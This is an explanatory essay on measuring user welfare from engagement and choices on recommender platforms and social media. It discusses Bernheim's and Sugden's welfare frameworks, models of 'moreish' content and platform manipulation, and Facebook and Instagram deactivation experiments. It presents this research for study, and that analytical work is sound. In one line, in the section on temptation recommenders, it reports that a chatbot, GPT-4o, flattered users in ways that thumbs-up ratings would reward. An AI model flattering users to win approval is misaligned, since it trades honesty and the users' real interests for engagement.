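
People's long-run selves may also want different things. Ludwig and colleagues cite the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that lets employees commit future pay raises to their pensions. Among those who met with a financial consultant, 28 percent increased their saving at once and 56 percent chose to start at their next raise, but 16 percent chose no increase.

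### Choosing the frame

An evaluator could ask the user which choice to honor, so that the user resolves the conflict instead of the evaluator. But Bernheim's objection to adding a third framed choice applies here too, because a user might favor the choice made on the settings page when asked at noon and the one made in the app when asked at midnight. Under P*, adding the user's answer to the accepted choices can't break the tie, because added choices never create a ranking.

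Sugden doubts the method for a different reason. The method assumes that people are most in control when they step back and approve or disapprove of their ordinary preferences. Sugden thinks of autonomy as a person's own sense of being in control, which someone can have without judging their preferences in this way.

### Working backward from a model

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant took a different approach in 2006, modeling how people choose from ordered lists. A feed is an ordered list, and people tend to favor what comes first. If a theory correctly describes how order distorts choices, an analyst can use it to infer people's preferences from those choices, even when every observed choice is distorted. Rubinstein and Salant claimed that P* gives the wrong answer for their model.

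Bernheim answers that they skipped the exclusion step. If eye-tracking and memory tests show that people miss items low on a list, an analyst can exclude choices from long lists and keep choices between pairs. On this view, the two approaches agree once someone has gathered the evidence that the model assumes.

Models also have a problem that better data may not solve. In one of Bernheim's examples, everyone agrees that people choose the option with the highest score on one scale from among those that pass a threshold on another. If the options are videos, Norman thinks the first scale measures how eye-catching a video is and the second measures how good it is, so people watch the most eye-catching video that is good enough. Norma thinks the reverse, so people watch the best video that is eye-catching enough. Both accounts predict exactly the same viewing, but Norman and Norma disagree about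 whether it is good for the viewer.

Recommender systems also rely on an assumption of this kind. Ludwig and colleagues point out that designers of traditional recommenders assume people's choices are correct apart from random noise, while designers of nudges assume that everyone errs in the same direction.

### Consistent choosers and weighted frames

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck assume less about how people choose, but they do assume that each person has one consistent set of preferences. They rely on the people whose choices don't change with the frame. Suppose an app randomly assigns users a default feed, and 70 percent choose the calmer feed when it is the default, but only 40 percent do when the engaging feed is the default. If making a feed the default never puts anyone off choosing it, then 40 percent choose the calmer feed either way, 30 percent choose the engaging feed either way,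 and 30 percent go along with the default. Among the consistent choosers, 40 out of 70, or 57 percent, prefer the calmer feed.

This gives an evaluator verdicts for 70 percent of the users despite a strong default effect. Inferring what the other 30 percent prefer requires a further assumption about how they resemble the rest. If Bernheim is right that people have no complete ranking in mind, those users may have no preference to discover.

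Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, model a planner who doesn't know which frame reveals what is good for a person. The planner gives each frame a weight, somewhat as a government weighs the competing interests of its citizens. For the user with two feeds, if the settings page gets weight q, the calmer feed is worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1 dollars, which is positive if q is above one-third.

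One contrary choice alone can no longer prevent a finding of harm. But someone has to choose q, and it can't be inferred from the user's choices. Naik and Reck also consider planners who dislike this uncertainty and therefore value policies that do reasonably well whichever frame is right.

### The objection that there is no inner self to recover

Several of these methods treat a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) defended their criticism of this view in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Sugden later restated the criticism, arguing that economists have never explained how the inner agent is supposed to reason. Psychologists can explain why a person chooses one thing at noon and another at midnight without treating either choice as correct.

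Sugden accepts that finding a range of values doesn't require an inner agent, and that *The Community of Advantage* (2018) was unfair to call this part of Bernheim's method "rather unhelpful". Sugden objects to the exclusion step, which assumes that an analyst can reconstruct what someone would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Sugden thinks this assumption may be reasonable for Norma's boxes of fruit but not for compound interest, where a final payout and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment and neither is the right one. Someone with no training in finance may never split the problem into facts and preferences the way an economist would.

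The objection applies to usage logs as well. The user who scrolls for 70 minutes a night spends nearly 18 full days a year on the feed. Both figures are true, but the yearly one sounds much worse. If the user keeps the engaging feed after hearing the nightly figure but drops it after hearing the yearly one, an evaluator has no obvious way to tell which reaction is better informed. The objection has less force in the earlier case, where the user believed the nightly figure was 15 minutes, because that belief is false in any unit.

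*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends Bernheim's method without relying on an inner rational agent. Thoma builds on Bernheim's view that people weigh their options only when they have to choose, and suggests that they start from desires about features of the options, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty. These desires don't always settle the choice. If a person picks whichever of two snacks is at eye level, there may be no fact about which one serves their desires best, and P* is then right to leave the two unranked. The standard for mistakes is still the person's own, because a choice counts as a mistake when it fails to serve their desires.

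Sugden replies that the desires may also shift with the situation. Someone may care most about novelty at midnight and about sleep on Sunday afternoon. This is a serious problem for any method meant to produce one complete ranking. It is less serious for Bernheim, who already allows people's basic judgments to vary with context, but it suggests that the ranges could often be wide.

### Judging by opportunity

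Sugden would rather evaluate people's options than their choices. Under the opportunity criterion, people are better off when they gain options without losing any. Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30, when you can know that a larger pension is better for you without deciding whether you will spend it on a cruise, your children or stray dogs.

By this criterion, a company improves its app if it adds a calmer feed and keeps the engaging one. The user's conflicting choices don't matter, so the company can't change the result by designing the screen cleverly. But if the company replaces one feed with the other, neither set of options contains the other, and the criterion can't rank them. Thoma notes that Sugden offers no other way to rank such sets. An evaluator trying to establish a shortfall would often have to compare sets like these.

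The criterion is also hard to apply to people who want fewer options, such as a user who would pay to make the engaging feed unavailable after midnight. Sugden allows that people may want to restrict their own future options, and concedes that the book showed "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often people recognize such problems in themselves.

Sugden accepts one kind of correction. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. Sugden doubts that car buyers would admit to ignoring fuel costs, so he rejects that argument for fuel-economy rules. An evaluator could show app users their guesses beside the log and ask whether they agree that they lose track of time at night. Those who agree have accepted that their uncorrected night-time choices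 are poor evidence, whether or not there is a rational self inside them.

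## Why engagement records cannot separate help from harm

A usage log can show someone that they scrolled for 70 minutes when they thought it was 15. Companies would also like to know whether those 70 minutes did the person any good, but they can't learn this from engagement alone. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, built around the example of a host who serves potato chips, shows that helpful and unhelpful sessions can look the same in the log.

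### A session with two selves

In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. An item is worth v to the user's reflective self while that self is still interested, and nothing once its interest ends. After each item, an interested reflective self stays interested with probability q.

The user may not be able to stop at that point. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. The reflective self can leave only after an item without this appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", from "moreish", a word for food such as chips that makes people want more.

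A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the parts together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)  
expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

"Utility" here means the net benefit to the user's reflective self, which knows its own weakness and decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, so engagement and utility are both zero.

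Suppose each item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1:

| Content | q | p | Average items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting, not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Equally interesting, very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Equally interesting, slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More lastingly interesting, not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

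A company that sees an average of ten items per session can't tell whether its users are gaining 10 or nothing.

Sessions can also grow longer and leave the user worse off when the content isn't moreish. Suppose a website stretches a short repair tutorial into a long series, so that q rises to 0.9 while the value of each item falls to 1.3. The average session is again ten items, but the user gains only 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

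More detailed records of session length don't help. In this model, swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the log doesn't record when impulse took over from interest. For example, if each item is worth 3, content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives an average session of 14 items and a utility of 16. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the average and spread of session lengths unchanged but lowers the utility to 1. Real platforms also record likes, comments and shares, which the model leaves out. To use those signals, someone has to assume how each one relates to what the reflective self wants.

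### Maximizing engagement

Suppose a company can change only the moreishness of its content, starting from the top row of the table. Each increase in p lengthens the average session, from five items to nine and then to ten, so each one passes an A/B test. Just beyond p = 5/6, the user stops opening the app and the session length falls to zero. Engagement is therefore highest when the user is on the verge of quitting and has a utility of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness varies. As long as visits still benefit the user a little, the company can make the content more moreish without losing them.

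Often, though, content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8 and W at 1:

| Moreishness (p) | Value of an item | Average items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 8 | 5 |
| About 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 0 |

Up to p = 0.5, engagement and utility rise together. A company that checked at this stage would correctly find that longer sessions were making its users better off. If it kept relying on that finding, it would raise p past the best setting and eventually eliminate the entire benefit.

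Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content is close to the best for the user when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. But a company can't confirm from session lengths that these conditions hold.

### What the model assumes

These numbers depend on accepting the long-run self as the judge of a session's worth. If the pleasure of each item watched on impulse counted for 0.5, the nine-item session would be worth 3 instead of 1. If it counted for 1, moreishness would do no harm.

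The model also makes the generous assumption that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. Anyone who would lose on average therefore stays away, which rules out total harm and leaves only shortfall and harmful direction. But if p rises to 0.9 in the first example while the user still believes it is 0.8, the user keeps opening the app, expecting to gain 1 per visit, and loses 4 on average.

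Another assumption is that items don't affect one another. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) instead models interest as declining with extended use, so an item that is good in itself can reduce the user's interest in later ones. Addiction violates the assumption more seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish it from moreishness because past use of an addictive product changes how people feel later, whether or not they go on using it. If heavy use made time away from an app less pleasant, W would fall, and the formula would give a larger benefit per item while the user's life was getting worse.

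The model's content also stays the same however people respond to it, whereas real feeds adapt to users' responses. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike across people. Algorithms trained to predict behavior therefore favor content that provokes such reactions, and the reactions become new training data.

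Lerman presents this as a framework and doesn't test it, but cites the MusicLab experiment, which shows how a ranking can distort the record of what people like. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead attracted more attention and extended their lead, so the download counts partly measured where a song had been on the list. Popularity varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality, measured separately, predicted its success poorly.

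### A platform that exploits its users' mistakes

The platform in the two-selves model is meant to help its users but misreads them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that maximizes profit and has more information than its users realize. The platform sells products that are either good or worthless. Buyers learn that a product is worthless only when bad news about it arrives, and some worthless products are "glossy," meaning that an attractive feature hides the bad news for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that give new players early success.

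At first, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. The platform then finds out by collecting data on similar customers, and the user doesn't suspect this. Suppose a good product is worth $1 and a bad one is worth nothing, half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user will pay 50 cents for any product. The platform knows that every glossy product is bad and that a product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good. At 50 cents, the user gains about 17 cents on average from a product without gloss and loses 50 cents on a glossy one.

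Whether the platform prefers to sell good products or glossy bad ones depends on how long gloss hides bad news. Users take the absence of bad news as a good sign and become willing to pay more. If gloss fades quickly, bad news soon arrives and the price collapses, so the platform earns more by steering people toward products that are likely to be good, and more data helps users. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform can charge a rising price for something worthless, and more data hurts users. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution summary of the research, treats users who quickly correct their own misunderstandings as equivalent to gloss that fades quickly.

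Before the platform learns which products are glossy, users' beliefs are right on average, so they get what they pay for and neither gain nor lose. When long-lasting gloss then makes them worse off, they would do better to buy nothing, so this model can produce the total harm that the two-selves model rules out.

Revenue is no better than session length as a sign of welfare, because the platform's profits rise whether its data helps users or hurts them. A wider selection isn't a reliable sign either. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when gloss is long-lasting and the platform already has enough products that look about equally promising, adding another makes users worse off on average. In the example above, where a quarter of all products are glossy, the chance that at least one is glossy is 68 percent among four products and 94 percent among ten.

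These results depend on users not suspecting manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform might be unable to use its extra information at all. Real customers probably fall between these two extremes. An evaluator could look for lasting gloss by asking buyers, including those who have stopped using the product, about it after a day, a month and several months.

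### Asking a small sample of users

Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out what kind of content a platform has. Right after a session, the company asks a sample of users how happy they are with the time they spent, then compares their answers with the length of the session.

Suppose each item is worth 4, time is worth 1 per item, q is 0.5 and p is 0.8. If the answers accurately reflect utility, the averages will look like this:

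| Items in the session | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 15 | −4.4 |

Satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, which suggests that the content is both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The long sessions are long mostly because of impulse. On average, the user's reflective self is interested in fewer than three items per session, however long the session lasts.

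The same survey can mislead a company about its latest update. Suppose each item is worth 3, q is 0.9, and the update raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. The average session grows from 11 items to 14, while utility falls from 19 to 16. But users with longer sessions report greater satisfaction both before and after the update, because lasting interest is still the main reason for long sessions. A company looking only at this pattern would conclude that lengthening sessions was good for people. To detect that the update did harm, it would need to compare average satisfaction between the two versions, preferably after assigning users to them at random.

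Companies can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the model, the unwanted part of a session averages p/(1 − p) items, so companies can estimate moreishness from the answers. But reducing unwanted use to zero would be the wrong goal. People who never open the app have no unwanted use, even if they would have enjoyed the app. And in the example where moreish content was also more enjoyable, the user was best off at p = 0.5, with an average of one unwanted item per session.

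### Watching how people respond to a change

Behavior becomes more informative when a company changes the product and has a theory of what the change does. A suggested break, for example, gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so users who were continuing on impulse will probably leave, while those who are still interested will probably continue. If many people leave at the break, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the content is moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

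Both inferences depend on the theory being right. A break may also annoy people, or remind them that they have to catch a train. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions like these depend on a designer's intuition about how a feature works and can't be drawn from the data alone.

A company can also check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people use the product. In the first example, at p = 0, everyone whose time is worth less than 2 per item uses the app. At p = 0.8, only people whose time is worth less than about 1.1 still do. The people with the best alternatives leave first, and the average session among those who remain goes up. A company that reports minutes per active user will therefore miss the drop in users. It should count everyone who was using the product when the test began.

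### Return visits

Someone may scroll on impulse late at night, but whether they come back next week could depend more on what they got out of it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to estimate value from the timing of visits. The title refers to the reflective self, which psychologists often call System 2. In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns:

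increase in return rate after time t = a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of value. a₁ and a₂ are how many extra visits each one directly triggers, which depends on what the user saw, and b₁ and b₂ are how fast the effects fade. The key assumption is that the effect of impulse fades faster. With b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, the settings in most of the simulations, 2 percent of the effect of impulse is left after one unit of time, compared with 37 percent of the effect of value. An algorithm can then work out which content leads to lasting returns and recommend more of it.

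Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will separate the two effects. They tested the method on simulated users whose behavior matched the model exactly. It recovered the users' preferences well when impulse faded much faster than value, but made very large errors when both faded at the same speed. The test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app forty times a day would need 70 years to produce that much data, so a company would have to pool the records of similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

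The method counts anything that brings people back after a long delay as value, so a habit that lasted for months would look like a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. They also warn that a company could raise its daily users by making sessions more impulsive, so a simple count of returning users has the same weakness as session length. These limits matter for chatbots that companies tune for return visits.

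The method can also miss benefits. People who find a good apartment stop visiting the rental site, and a chatbot that solves someone's problem may give them no reason to come back. The proof also requires that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, so it doesn't cover a feed that shows its most gripping posts to people who have been away for a week.

### Separating temptation from value

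Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine people's choices with their ratings. They give each item a level of enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a level of temptation, which is its immediate pull. Both choices and ratings depend on a weighted average of the two, but ratings give more weight to enrichment, since people usually reflect more when they judge something than when they pick it. In the paper's simulations, enrichment typically gets about a quarter of the weight in choices and three-quarters in ratings. With those weights, three invented videos would score as follows:

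| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cats | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A recommender that follows choices will suggest the cats, and one that follows ratings will suggest the documentary. Either can be a mistake, depending on what the user would do otherwise. Suppose the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 4.75. A user who is offered only the documentary will gamble. The popular science video is tempting enough to prevent that, and it has an enrichment of 6. But if the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 4.5, the popular science video keeps the student from studying. The documentary is then the better suggestion because the student will ignore it and study.

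One researcher ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. Recommending worthwhile things doesn't do much good if people have more tempting options.

The proposed recommender picks the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, including enrichment from what users do off the platform. It beat all the other recommenders in simulations that Anwar and colleagues presented at a conference in September 2025. When activities outside the platform were less enriching than its content, a recommender that followed clicks did better than one that followed ratings, because it kept people away from those activities. Optimizing for engagement can therefore help users whose other options are bad enough.

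Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data didn't show which films users had been offered, so the researchers simulated the recommendations, and they assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone. They fitted their model to this data, then compared recommenders as if the fitted model were the real world. Their method performed best again, but this comparison can't show whether real viewers would be better off.

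The assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices seems plausible for a film someone has finished, but less so for a thumbs-up given seconds after reading a chatbot's answer. Using OpenAI's thumbs-up data to measure enrichment would probably have meant counting GPT-4o's flattery as a benefit. The method also needs an estimate of how enriching people's other activities are, which Anwar and colleagues suggest getting from brief surveys. A company that underestimates this will keep people on its platform when they have something better to do.

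*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) makes the comparison with other activities explicit for apps that suggest places to go. It proposes two tests for a suggestion. The first is whether the outing is likely enough to be worth the trip, and the second is whether it comes close to the user's best option. These roughly correspond to total harm and shortfall for a single recommendation. For instance, suppose a restaurant across town offers 30 units of enjoyment, and the trip takes away 20. The restaurant passes the first test, but if a nearby café offers 18 and the trip takes away only 3, the restaurant is worse by 5 and may fail the second. When no suggestion passes the test in use, the app can leave users to choose for themselves.

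Uğurel and Yabe tested these rules on simulated travelers, whose enjoyment and alternatives they could calculate exactly. Nobody can observe both a real person's evening at the restaurant and the evening they would have had without the recommendation.

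## Comparing people with and without the product

Researchers estimate how a product such as Facebook affects its users in two main ways. They ask users how much money they would want in exchange for leaving, or they pay randomly chosen users to leave and compare them with users who stay. The amounts people name suggest that social media does them a lot of good, but the comparisons suggest that leaving makes them feel slightly better.

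### Asking for a price

If a researcher asks users how much money they would want for giving up an app, the users have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher figure might bring a higher payment. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method in 1964 that removes this reason. The user names the smallest payment they would accept for, say, four weeks without the app, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the user's figure, the user gives up the app and receives the full offer. Otherwise, the user keeps the app and receives no money.

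Suppose four weeks of an app are worth $50 to a user, and the computer is equally likely to draw any offer from $0 to $200. Asking for $80 changes the outcome only if the offer falls between $50 and $80, and the user might then miss a $70 payment for giving up something worth $50. Asking for $30 changes the outcome only if the offer falls between $30 and $50, and the user might then have to give up the app for $40. Neither lie can help, because the amount the user asks for never affects the size of the payment.

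However, the penalty for a small lie is small. Someone who would accept $50 but asks for $60 misses out on one offer in twenty and loses $5 on average when that happens, so the expected loss is 25 cents. The method therefore depends on people understanding it and taking it seriously.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used the method to ask American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Each student accepted or refused a series of offers until the answers narrowed the valuation to a range of $20. 87 percent of the students correctly answered a question about how asking for more would affect their chance of getting paid. When the researchers showed students the valuations their answers implied, a third disagreed at least once and redid the choices, but only 5 percent disagreed again after a second try.

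When a product is free, the whole valuation counts as consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. But some of that valuation may have little to do with the product. Students in this study had to share their account names and upload screenshots of their phone use, so the prices they asked included compensation for the inconvenience. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

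### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues used both methods before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited people through Facebook ads and asked each person for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median was $100 and the average about $180. Multiplying the average by roughly 172 million American users gives an estimated consumer surplus of $31 billion for four weeks.

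The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who would leave for less than $102, paid them $102 to deactivate, and let the rest carry on as usual. Leaving freed about an hour a day. People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarized.

People who gave up Facebook reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the control group did. The price they put on giving it up again was also lower, by as much as 14 percent.

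### Why demand $100 to feel better?

One explanation is that people wrongly predict what life without Facebook will be like. The lower prices afterward fit this, because people who had just spent four weeks away knew more about what it was like. Their later valuations could serve as the second choice in Bernheim's test for mistakes. But the test also requires a false belief, and the experience may have changed people's tastes instead of correcting their beliefs. Someone who loses the habit of checking Facebook may want it less without having been wrong about it before. The drop was also only 14 percent, which lowers a valuation of $100 to $86, still a lot to demand for giving up something that lowers your mood.

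People may also use Facebook for reasons that a mood survey misses. A woman might use it to follow a sick cousin's progress and sell her old furniture, and accept feeling slightly worse. The drop in news knowledge is evidence that people who leave lose something other than enjoyment. The value she puts on Facebook may be correct if welfare means getting what one prefers, but the survey is the better guide if welfare means pleasure and the absence of pain.

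The two findings also describe partly different people. The median of $100 came from everyone who gave a price, but the gain in well-being was measured only among those willing to leave for less than $102. Facebook may be very good for the people who refused to leave at that price and slightly bad for many of those who accepted.

Self-control could also matter. A person might demand money to leave Facebook tonight and still wish they used it less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this possibility directly in a 2022 experiment on digital addiction.

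The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because researchers have no agreed way to convert standard deviations of mood into dollars. If a user would pay $10 for a mood improvement of this size and gets $110 of other benefits from Facebook, a valuation of $100 is correct. So the experiment gives a reason to doubt the valuations, but it doesn't show that Facebook was bad for its users overall.

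### Predicting choices from reported well-being

Bernheim's method for predicting informed choices from survey answers starts with things people understand well, such as a gym membership or a regular dinner with friends. For each one, a researcher measures how much people value it and surveys them about life with and without it. The researcher works out how the survey answers relate to the valuations, then applies that relationship to a product whose valuations are in doubt.

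In an invented example, people's informed choices show that they pay $15 for each extra point on a mood scale and $10 for each extra point on a scale of feeling in touch with others. Leaving Facebook for a month raises mood by one point and lowers the feeling of being in touch by four. The predicted value of keeping Facebook is then:

(4 × $10) − (1 × $15) = $25

An informed user would keep Facebook, even though leaving would improve their mood. If leaving lowered their sense of being in touch by only one point, Facebook's net value to them would be −$5, and they would be better off without it.

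This method uses people's own choices to determine how much mood matters compared with everything else. But it assumes that the relationship found for gyms and dinners also holds for Facebook. It also needs survey questions about what people stand to lose, because a researcher who asked only about mood could not detect the value of following the sick cousin.

### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues ran experiments that were much larger than the 2018 study. They covered Instagram as well as Facebook, and used software to record how some participants used their phones. They published the results in November 2026 in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

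| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in daily minutes on the platform | −37 | −20 |
| Change in daily minutes on all phone apps | −9 | Close to zero |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Group that appears to drive the effect | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18 to 24 |

Allcott and colleagues had the control group leave the platform for the first week so that everyone would see themselves as taking part in a deactivation study. If only one group had left, its members might have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it, and people in the control group might have been more likely to drop out of the study. By the last survey, which asked about feelings over the past four weeks, the control group had been free to use the platform for five. The study therefore compared people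 who were away during those four weeks with people who had mostly returned to normal use.

The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. Considered alone, it would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). But the researchers tested 61 outcomes, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three would look significant even if leaving had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the Instagram result no longer met their threshold, while the Facebook result easily did.

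Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for older women and for younger and older men were less than half as large, and none was clearly different from zero. This fits a common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

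Heavy users did not benefit detectably more than lighter users, although they gave up more. People who followed more political pages didn't either, so there was no sign that election news caused the effect. People who felt worse at the start didn't clearly benefit more, although they had in the 2018 study.

### What the comparison leaves out

People who left Facebook in 2020 moved about three-quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Instagram moved all of it. The experiments therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other phone use. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to quit Instagram, but it is a poor test of whether social media as a whole is harmful, because an equally harmful replacement would hide the harm of the app that people left.

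The 2018 study found a bigger shift to life offline, but it relied on people's own accounts of how they spent their time. The phone records are more reliable, although they cover only a quarter to a third of the participants and don't include computers or television.

Having the control group leave Facebook for a week only partly hid who was in which group, since participants knew whether they had agreed to leave for one week or six. Someone who had just earned $150 for staying off Facebook might have wanted to believe that it did them good. If so, the true benefit is even smaller than the reported one.

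Six weeks may also be too short to show the long-run effects of leaving. A person who leaves for good might eventually rebuild friendships offline, which would make the benefit larger than the experiments suggest, or gradually lose touch with people, which would make it smaller.

Only a small share of the people invited to these studies take part. For one study, Meta, which owns Facebook, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about 1 in 600 of them completed the last survey. Participants had to be willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so the study excluded those who valued it most. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but only for traits they had measured, such as education, political party and time spent on the platform.

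Deactivating an account removes friends' posts, groups, advertisements and the ranking algorithm at once. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to change only the feed.

### How far the sceptics are right

People who doubt the case against social media have good evidence about the average adult. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people left social media for at least a week. The estimated improvements ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the largest came from a study of only 140 people. The average, giving more weight to the more precise studies, was 0.11. The two far larger experiments in 2020 found improvements of about half that or less.

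The effect is also small compared with other differences in people's emotional state. In the 2020 data, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar Democrats, eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. If Facebook were making the typical adult user miserable, an experiment of this size should have found a much bigger improvement when people left.

An experiment that removes one person at a time from social media can't measure what happened when a whole generation joined, so its results don't justify concluding that social media has had little effect on young people's mental health. Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The estimated benefit of leaving Instagram for people that age is about 17 percent of this change. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading that figure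 as the share of the change that Instagram caused. A person who leaves for a few weeks still lives among friends who use Instagram, and those friends may be harder to meet, or may talk about things the person has missed.

### When everyone else leaves too

Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure this difference by asking students for three valuations, each covering four weeks:

1. How much would you need to leave the platform while everyone else stays?
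2. How much would you need to leave if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at your university to leave for money?
3. How much would you need, or give up, to have the accounts of all participating students switched off, including your own?

For the third valuation, students first chose between switching the platform off for everyone and leaving things as they were. Those who chose to switch it off then had to say whether they would still do so if offered money to keep it on. A student who turned down $20 was in effect giving up $20 to get rid of the platform.

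| Average valuation by users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed to switch everyone off | −$24 | −$6 |

The first row is the usual measure of consumer surplus, and it suggests that both platforms benefit their users a great deal. The second row is lower because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The sign changes in the third row, where the average user would pay $24 to have TikTok gone from campus for four weeks, or $6 for Instagram.

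The usual measure compares using TikTok with being left out of it. The third valuation compares using TikTok with a campus where nobody does. If we count life on a campus without the platform as zero, the averages imply the following values for a user:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this user | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this user | −$79 | −$53 |

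The last row is the value of using the platform along with everyone else minus the payment needed to leave alone. For TikTok, this is −24 − 55 = −79. A student in this position keeps using TikTok because being the only one without it would be worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning that people choose to use a product they would prefer didn't exist. People can be in this trap without making a mistake or lacking self-control.

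Students who did not use the platforms provide a partial check on the last row. On average, they would give up $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Both amounts are smaller than the $79 and $53 in that row, as one might expect from people who had decided they did not need the platforms. However, the Instagram figure comes from only 25 non-users.

The second valuation shows why the trap would be hard to escape. About 70 percent of users still wanted to be paid to leave TikTok, even when others had been asked to leave. If a campus agreed to give it up, many students would be tempted to go back once the rest had left. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may like being among the few who know the latest trends, or may use the platform mainly for information.

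### Does the trap solve the puzzle?

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that their results help explain how social media can have a large consumer surplus and still harm people's well-being. But the people in the deactivation experiments left while their friends stayed. According to the table, that is the worst of the three situations, yet they felt slightly better.

The results may differ because students on TikTok aren't like adults on Facebook. People who leave may also lose things that mood surveys miss. Or, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge, people may overestimate how bad it is to be left out. When the researchers asked TikTok users who wanted a world without the app how they would feel as the only one to leave, 35 percent mentioned missing out, but 33 percent said they would be indifferent.

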